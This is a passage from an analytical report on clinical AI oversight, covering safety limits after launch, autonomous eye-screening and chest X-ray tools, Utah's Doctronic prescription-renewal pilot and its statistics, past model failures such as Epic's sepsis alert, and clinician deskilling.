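5. **Whether clinicians' own skills change.** At Penda, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI. They may have learned to avoid mistakes, or only to write notes that satisfy the software. Having them work on some cases without it would help to tell which.

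The randomised trial recorded six deaths in all, too few for a comparison of deaths to reveal even a large change in risk. Reviewers attributed no serious event to the AI, but with about 4,700 patients in the AI group, the true rate of such harm could still be around 1 in 1,600. Across Penda's 400,000 annual visits, that would be about 250 people a year.

The trial had an independent safety board, which reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. A hospital needs a similar group once the software is in routine use, with limits set before launch. The relevant function should stop at once after events such as a serious injury that the AI's advice probably caused, or a fault that hides urgent alerts, so clinicians must know how to work without it.

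Other limits can be numerical. In the trial, reviewers rated 1.1% of red alerts as clearly unsafe and inappropriate. At that rate, a hospital that reviews 200 alerts a month should expect about two such alerts. Seven or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1 month in 100, so it would be sensible to suspend the alerts and investigate at that point.

The software should also return to silent running whenever its model changes, even if the new model scores better on tests, because that model might raise more alerts or phrase them differently.

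Finally, a hospital should set a date for deciding whether the software is worth keeping. At Penda the LLM cost about 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. If a large enough trial shows no benefit, a hospital with higher costs or longer visits could reasonably switch off the tool even if it harms nobody.

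## Letting the AI decide alone

A hospital that has tested an AI system on real patients may find that its clinicians rarely improve on the software's decisions. It then has to decide whether their review is still worth the time. Leaving aside the correct answers that a reviewer spoils, the benefit of her review is:

harm prevented per case = e × c × h

As before, *e* is the AI's error rate and *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects. The new term, *h*, is the harm done by an error that nobody stops. Suppose the AI makes a mistake in 2 of every 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches half of them. If each review takes two minutes, she spends about 33 hours to catch one mistake. That is very little time to spend preventing a stroke, but a lot if the mistake would only have caused a week of dry skin.

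Five conditions make it safer to drop the review. A narrow task keeps *e* low because fewer cases arise that the software's makers did not foresee. If someone can later check whether the answer was right, the hospital can measure *e* instead of guessing it. If staff can notice and reverse the harm in time, *h* stays small. If the software reliably hands difficult cases to a clinician, it no longer decides the cases where *e* is highest. Finally, the software needs an independent audit, because the seller has a reason to report a low *e* and because *e* can rise after launch.

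### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks, but many miss them.

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, decides whether an adult with diabetes has more than mild retinal damage. An assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No clinician interprets the photographs first. In April 2018, it became the first device the FDA authorised to make such a screening decision alone.

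The authorisation excluded people under 22, anyone with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, anyone previously treated for retinal disease, and pregnant women, whose eye disease can progress quickly. If the photographs are too poor to grade, the assistant retakes them. If they are still too poor, the patient goes to a specialist.

Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial in 2018. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 American primary care sites, and a specialist reading centre provided the reference diagnoses using more detailed images. The software's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, and it gave a result for 96.1% of patients. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, software this accurate would miss about 26 of them, or roughly 3% of everyone it cleared. The disease usually progresses slowly, so another test a year later gives most of those patients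 another chance to be diagnosed. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the product. The trial measured the software's accuracy but not its effect on patients' sight.

Researchers later studied whether patients get tested and treated. In a randomised trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, 164 people aged 8 to 21 either had the AI test during a visit to their diabetes clinic or received a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the test, while only 22% of the others saw a specialist. The process can still fail after the test, since 36% of the patients with a positive AI result did not go on to see a specialist. The participants were younger than the FDA's authorisation allows, so the trial is better evidence of the convenience of testing in the clinic than of the AI's accuracy in adults.

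The product spread slowly at first. Kevin Wu and colleagues studied American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only about 15,000 for AI tests for diabetic eye disease, though tens of millions of Americans have diabetes.

The manufacturer accepts liability for the software's performance and carries malpractice insurance. The clinic is still responsible for testing the right patients, taking adequate photographs and following up referrals.

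### Reporting normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues reports on adult chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal and its confidence is high enough. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist, so the software never has to name a disease.

Louis Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists set the reference answers. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The radiologists' original reports had identified only about 72% of the abnormal ones.

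The software therefore missed far less than the radiologists did, but it also cleared few X-rays. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones and 10 abnormal ones, one of which was critical. A hospital would have saved about one reading in twelve. One critical miss in 130 cleared X-rays is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 4%, which is too wide a range for a hospital to rely on. The British silent trial gives a more precise figure of about one clinically significant miss in 400 cleared X-rays, but a hospital would need to repeat the measurement with its own software and patients.

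ChestLink received the European Union's CE mark in 2022, but a country's own rules may still require a doctor to report every X-ray. An American hospital would need a product that the FDA has authorised to report X-rays without a doctor. When no radiologist signs the report, the manufacturer and the hospital share responsibility, so their contract should specify who compensates a patient whose tumour the software missed.

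### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has allowed Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with physicians, to test AI on a treatment decision, the renewal of prescriptions. Its contract with the state was signed in October 2025, although it was published as the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Office can temporarily waive particular state rules so that a company can test a product. For this test, the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce rules against unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription.

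The AI decides whether a patient may have another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, new illnesses and other medicines. If the answers fit the guidelines, it approves the renewal. The price is $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

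The original list had about 190 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the exclusions as controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests.

The software must pass a case to a physician if it finds conflicting information, a newer prescription with a different dose, or signs of a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. If the software can't verify the patient or the prescription, it declines the request and gives the patient an address for technical support.

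The contract makes Doctronic responsible for operating the system and leaves patients free to sue. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and companies must either buy malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves. It also says the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the contract. There, the licensing division agrees not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI, if they have no direct contact with the patient. A physician's name on the prescription is therefore weak evidence that a physician is accountable for that renewal.

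### How the state would withdraw physician review

The contract sets out three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review described the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the contract set it at 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the rule. According to its FAQ page, a group of drugs can now move to phase two only after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the Office's approval.

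The contract for Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah requires physicians to review every phase-two decision, and sampling starts only in phase three. The state's April 2026 letter to its medical board also describes physicians reviewing phase-two renewals soon after the AI issues them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases.

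### What a clean record of 250 cases can show

If the true rate of serious errors is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − r) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an AI makes no serious errors in 250 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 cases without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.24%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals a year would include about 240 serious errors.

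The change to counting by drug group matters a great deal. Suppose that 10 of the first 250 renewals were for blood thinners and none of the 10 contained a serious error. Those 10 cases are compatible with a serious error rate of up to 26% for blood thinners. Under the old rule, the AI could still have started renewing blood thinners without prior review, based on a record made up mostly of allergy and blood pressure tablets. The new rule requires 250 renewals from the group that includes blood thinners, though a group can still combine drugs with quite different risks.

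The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 2.4%. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the first ones and that the software stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The count of cases should restart after a change like that.

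Phase three would be unlikely to catch rare errors. If the AI issued 2,000 renewals a month and four contained a serious error, a random check of 5% would have about a one in five chance of including any of the four, and a check of 10% about a one in three chance. Reviewers would find more errors by also examining every renewal for the riskiest drugs and every patient who later went to hospital.

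### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information, and a second physician then looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

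The 91% measures how often the AI matched one physician. The 97% counts a case as agreement if either of two physicians agreed with the AI. Because the second physician looked only at the disputed cases, this step could raise the figure but not lower it. A second look at the renewals the first physician had approved might have found some that she should have questioned. The 91% is the better figure for deciding whether the AI can replace the usual single reviewer.

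Doctronic's proposal to the state includes a third number, 99.2%, which is the share of 500 urgent care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study that produced this number. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of those visits. Urgent care is a different task, so this study can't show how well the AI renews prescriptions.

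The AI did not recommend renewal in the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians agreed with it in 69% of them. Out of 100 requests, the physician and the AI agreed on about 85. In 9, the physician thought the AI was too cautious, and in 6 or 7 she wanted more information before approving a renewal that the AI had recommended. Neither physician was satisfied in about 2. The 6 or 7 renewals would go straight to the pharmacy once prior review ends, though a request for more information doesn't mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone.

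Utah set stricter terms for Legion Health, which uses AI to renew psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion must exceed 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's results would fail the first test on either figure, 91% or 97%. Doctronic's contract lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Even Legion's first test is not very demanding statistically. It allows up to four disagreements in 250 requests, so software with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass by luck about one time in eight.

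### Agreement with physicians and the health of patients

Even a very high agreement rate would not show that the renewals were safe. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed them using the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a patient's new kidney disease, or the patient didn't know she had it, the physician and the AI could easily agree on a harmful renewal. Automation bias could also raise the agreement rate.

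Patient outcomes could reveal harm that the reviewer missed. The state could compare how often patients were hospitalized with bleeding, ran out of their medicine, or had poorly controlled blood pressure after AI renewals and after ordinary ones. The contract's benchmarks instead cover agreement, technical success, requests for a physician, customer satisfaction and speed. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but a patient who bleeds will go to an emergency department, which may have no reason to contact the company.

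About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the Office of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that safeguards substantially limited the danger to ordinary users. The Office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. On that timetable, the AI could start renewing prescriptions without prior review before anyone knew whether patients were better off.

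Measuring how often the AI and physicians agree is still useful early in a pilot, because the results are available within days, while a study of rare harms needs thousands of patients. A low agreement rate is a good reason to keep physicians reviewing the AI's decisions, though their review may still be needed even when the rate is high.

### The dispute with the medical board

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They also argued that every refill requires a new review of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without one a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

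The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They offered to share the data and consult the board on future proposals, but said the board's role is only advisory and criticised it for writing the letter outside a public meeting.

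The state's reply reasonably answers the request for immediate suspension, since phase one keeps a human in the loop. It doesn't answer the board's objection to AI-driven refills in general, because the later phases are meant to remove the physician's prior approval. The board compared the AI with a careful reassessment at every refill, but the Office's May 2026 memo describes ordinary practice as much less thorough, with covering clinicians often approving refills from a queue after little individual review. The fair comparison is with the care patients get now, which neither side had measured.

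Critics also wanted the AI to see patients' full medical records, because a dispensing record shows which drugs a pharmacy supplied but not kidney tests, blood pressure or a recent hospital stay. The Office decided not to require this, noting that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that pharmacists in most states may already give limited refills from dispensing records alone. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and ask why if they decline both.

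The memo's own proposals undermine its argument that records would add little safety because the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. It called for current laboratory results before refills of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also named metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as one for which kidney tests are relevant. The argument may hold for an allergy tablet, but not for the whole list. The memo also conceded that missing information matters most in long-term disease.

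The Office had better grounds for stressing the harm of missed medicines. It cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. But that figure includes people who forget their tablets, can't afford them or don't want them, and faster renewals would help few of them. Matt Pavelle, another Doctronic co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and even that share includes people who can't pay.

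The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and deleting terms in which Doctronic claimed it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same terms had capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and now bars companies in these pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

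The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe, effective and fair. It argued that agreement rates alone can't establish safety, and that an evaluation should look for missed clinical problems, medication errors and worse results in underserved groups. It also described a refill request as a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) similarly says that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. The contract partly protects these check-ups by limiting how many refills a patient can get before seeing a clinician, in person or by video.

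The Stanford article had also criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. The state later partly addressed this criticism. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists a third-party evaluation as under way. If the evaluation only confirms that Doctronic counted its agreements correctly, most of the College's questions will remain unanswered.

### Where the pilot stands

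KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the dispute, even though federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions.

Utah has not yet let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions alone, despite early headlines about renewals without doctors. Fierce Healthcare found the state's pilot still in phase one seven months after it began. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended.

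The agreement ran for 12 months, to late October 2026, and does not renew automatically. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (4 November 2026) reports that the state kept the programme after the board's protest, but it doesn't mention an extension, so it is unclear whether the pilot has continued into a second year.

### The three decisions against the five conditions

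| Condition | Diabetic eye screening | Normal chest X-rays | Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes, one disease | Partly, since "normal" rules out many diseases | Partly, one action but many drugs |
| Checkable answer | Yes, by a specialist's examination | Mostly, by a second reading or later scans | Poorly, since no test shows that a renewal was right |
| Reversible harm | Usually, with another test in a year | Sometimes, but a missed tumour can grow | Depends on the drug |
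| Reliable escalation | Good, if patients attend the specialist | Good, except for confident misses | Unproven, as it relies on what patients report |
| Independent audit | FDA review before sale, with local checks still needed | Outside studies, with local checks still needed | Begun |

Eye screening has the strongest case for automation. The main weakness of the screening is that patients may not reach the specialist, and having a clinician review the photographs would not fix that. A clinic would do better to spend the money for that review on someone who books the specialist appointments.

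A hospital could reasonably let software report normal chest X-rays if it has measured the miss rate among several thousand of its own X-rays that the software cleared, and found it no worse than its radiologists'. Without that measurement, published accuracy figures are too uncertain to justify leaving the X-rays unread by a radiologist. A radiologist should still read the X-rays of patients with worrying symptoms.

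Utah does not yet have the evidence to end prior review for Doctronic's whole list. Because reviews are counted by drug group, the state could end prior review first for medicines whose mistaken renewal does little harm, such as allergy tablets, while physicians continue to review blood thinners. Before doing so, it should set a pass mark, have physicians outside the company judge a sample of renewals with access to the patients' full records, and start tracking hospital visits.

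The state's newer acne pilot with Nolla Health meets more of these conditions, although its AI starts new treatments. The software can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The state requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed safety exclusions before prior review can end. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews, so someone outside the company has a say in whether the software is ready.

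## Why clinicians and AI engineers need some of each other's knowledge

A hospital that sets a pass mark for an AI system, or checks whether the system has met it, needs people who understand both its patients and the software. Clinicians usually know the patients, and the engineers who build the software know how it works. Three failures from before large language models show what can go wrong when nobody combines the two kinds of knowledge.

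### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models estimated each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, their area under the ROC curve was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a fixed weight.

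A less accurate method in the same project produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent home people who needed intensive care to survive.

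The data showed the risk of dying with the usual treatment, whereas the admission decision depends on the risk of dying without it. A model can therefore correctly predict what will happen under usual care and still be dangerous as a guide to admission. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the pneumonia model correct for health insurers, who want that prediction, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

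Any doctor who treats pneumonia could have seen that the rule was dangerous, but only if someone showed it to her, because the neural network contains no readable rules. A computer scientist could read the rule but might not know that asthma patients went straight to intensive care. The project had both kinds of expertise, since its team included computer scientists, the physician Michael Fine, and Greg Cooper, who has both a medical degree and a doctorate.

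The team knew several ways to correct how the neural network handled asthma, such as retraining it without that information. They rejected the network anyway, because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, in which they could see and change the weight on asthma, and no patient was harmed.

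In 2015, Caruana and colleagues analysed 14,199 patients from the project with a newer kind of model, which produces graphs of how the predicted risk changes with each fact about the patient. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it also contained the asthma pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk too, perhaps for the same reason. The heart rate graph made sense only to someone who knew how staff had filled in the records, because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it.

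*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool that lets users edit such graphs directly, and uses it to reset the risk for asthma patients to the average. The paper calls this a conservative edit, because their true risk without intensive care may be higher than average. That risk can't be calculated from the data, since most of these patients did receive intensive care. A clinician has to estimate it, and an engineer has to check how the change affects other predictions.

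### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined widely used software that helps choose these patients. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. For others in the top 45%, the software prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

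The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, rather than how ill the patient would be. Cost seemed a reasonable substitute because sicker people's care usually costs more. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

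A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An engineer who checked only the accuracy of the predictions would have found little wrong. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, and the software did not use race as an input. The fault was in the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. To find it, someone had to know that the label was cost and that equally sick people can receive very different amounts of care.

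The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. A doctor who considers one patient at a time can't easily notice a pattern across thousands.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together they then tried a label that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%, without any change to the inputs or the training method. Choosing the label was partly a decision about the programme's purpose. The high-risk group picked by a model trained to predict chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared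 with 16.5% for the group picked by a model trained to predict cost, so a health system that cared only about spending might prefer the second model.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported areas under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of them had sepsis. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

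Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the way Epic had labelled sepsis cases. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

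Including antibiotics among the model's inputs made this worse. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so she learns little from an alert that relies on the order. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received any tests or treatment.

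Some hospital staff could have seen the problem. Epic, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, said that the full formula and its inputs were available to administrators at customers' hospitals. But an administrator might not have understood the implications of including antibiotics, and a sepsis specialist who did understand them might never have seen the inputs.

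The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled area under the curve of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range across individual studies from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figures may therefore have been accurate for the three sites where it tested the model, but other hospitals could not assume they applied to their own patients.

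Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model. It did almost as well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so its predictions don't just reflect what clinicians already suspect.

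It still needs careful handling. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. The evaluation also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, over four years after the Michigan study.

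The three cases show that people with the right mix of knowledge can find faults that ordinary accuracy tests miss. They don't show how common such faults are, because researchers rarely write papers about sound models that engineers built without a doctor's help. Mistakes are also easier to spot in hindsight than during development.

### The argument from speed

People often argue that clinicians and AI engineers need some of each other's knowledge because both fields now change too fast for them to rely on what they learned as students. This is largely true of AI products. The randomised trial in Kenya enrolled patients in mid-2025, and GPT-4o was two years old when the results appeared in June 2026.

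Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top score in March 2023, o1 in December 2024, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The leading model changed at least three times in those three and a half years, and probably more often, because this list is only a selection. GPT-5 took the lead within weeks of the Kenyan trial's last enrolment.

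Evidence can also lag behind software that changes slowly. Nearly four years passed between the release of Epic's second sepsis model and the publication of the four-system test. Many products never have a randomised trial. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA, only 22 of which had been through one. They also cite an AMA survey in which the share of American physicians who said they used AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Someone at the hospital will therefore often have to judge a product on weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

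The claim about medicine is much less sound. Articles on medical education often say that medical knowledge doubles every 73 days, a figure from a 2011 paper by Peter Densen of the University of Iowa, *Challenges and Opportunities Facing Medical Education*. Densen gave doubling times of 50 years in 1950, 7 years in 1980 and 3.5 years in 2010, and projected 0.2 years, or 73 days, for 2020. He did not explain how these figures were measured.

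The projection does not fit the earlier figures. The doubling time halved over the 30 years to 2010, but it would have had to shrink by a factor of more than 17 over the next ten. Doubling every 73 days also means five doublings a year, which would multiply medical knowledge by 32 in a year and by more than 30 million during a five-year degree.

The number of publications doesn't support it either. PubMed, the main database of medical research, has close to 40 million records and gains roughly 1.5 million a year. It is therefore growing by about 4% a year, a rate at which it would double in about 18 years. Even this rate overstates how fast a doctor's knowledge goes out of date, because most new papers don't change how anyone should treat a patient.

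Revisions to clinical guidelines are a better measure, because they record changes in what doctors should do. In 2001, Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked 17 American guidelines against newer evidence and estimated that half would be out of date after 5.8 years. In 2014, Mark Neuman and colleagues followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines and found that about 80% remained in the next edition. Both studies are old, and fields such as cancer treatment may change faster, but the findings suggest that what doctors should do changes over years rather than weeks.

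How quickly AI changes is therefore a good reason for a hospital to have some people who follow it closely, but not to teach every clinician about the current models, because much of that teaching would be out of date before they could use it.

### Knowledge that lasts

Some knowledge about AI lasts much longer than any model:

| | Lasts for decades | Can date within a few years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | How care shapes the data, how to question a label, how to test a model on local patients | Which model is best, how to prompt it, which mistakes it tends to make |
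| Medicine | How to take a history and examine a patient, how the body works, how common diseases progress | First-choice drugs, treatment thresholds, some definitions of disease |

The pneumonia team understood in the 1990s that treatment can distort the data a model learns from. Epic's 2018 sepsis model had a closely related fault, and someone who had studied the pneumonia case would have had reason to ask why its inputs included antibiotics. The same question applies to a language model that reads doctors' notes, because the notes contain the doctors' suspicions, as they did in the Boston emergency study.

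Some research findings stay relevant for the same reason. GPT-4o is out of date, but clinicians could easily neglect a newer model's alerts, as they did with GPT-4o's in Kenya.

Engineers need to keep in touch with clinicians after a model is finished because medical definitions can change. In 2016, an international group of experts redefined sepsis, putting more weight on organ failure. A model trained on the older definition would be predicting a somewhat different condition, even if its software and patients had not changed.

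This suggests teaching the lasting knowledge during professional training, and the knowledge specific to a tool when a hospital introduces it. A short session could then cover what data the tool receives, what it predicts and which mistakes it currently makes. The hospital would repeat the session after a major update.

### Losing the ability to work unaided

A clinician who supervises AI also has to keep the skills the AI might replace, because a reviewer who has lost them catches fewer errors. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan scored lower when some of ChatGPT's advice was wrong, which suggests that training in AI is not enough by itself to protect against wrong advice.

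The best-known evidence of deskilling is a Polish study of colonoscopy that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. The share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer before their next examination.

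Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, then used it in some colonoscopies and not in others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction of AI with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
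| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. If AI was the cause, doctors who were used to the highlights probably searched less carefully without them.

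The study had no comparison group of centres that continued without AI, so another change over the winter could have caused the fall. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have rushed. Patients in the second period may also have been less likely to have adenomas in ways that the adjustment did not capture. The rate with AI in the second period was lower than the unaided rate in the first, which would be surprising if only the doctors' reliance on AI had changed.

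Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, especially since the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. They may have become less attentive rather than less able. If so, the effect might disappear quickly once they noticed it, but regular unaided work would not be enough to prevent it.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a review written mainly by orthopaedic surgeons, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) cite the Polish study but report no replication of it. They argue that deskilling is a legitimate concern only when AI takes over a task completely. That is hard to reconcile with the Polish result, since the AI there only highlighted growths and the doctors remained in charge.

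Oettl and colleagues compare AI with the calculator, which freed mathematicians to work on harder problems. But people seldom need to check a calculator's answer, whereas the usual reason for keeping a clinician involved is that the AI may be wrong. The comparison works better for tasks that a hospital has fully automated on good evidence, because nobody depends on a clinician to catch errors in those tasks.

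The review also cites, as an example of AI improving skill, that radiology residents who used AI to score lung disease on X-rays made fewer errors and agreed with each other 22% more. However, they had the AI's help when they did this, so a study would have to test them afterwards without it to show that they had learned something.

According to the review, trainees are at greater risk than experienced doctors because they may never acquire the skill if they use AI from the start ("never-skilling"). A before-and-after study like the Polish one could not detect this, because trainees have no earlier performance to compare. A medical school would have to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it, and test both groups unaided.

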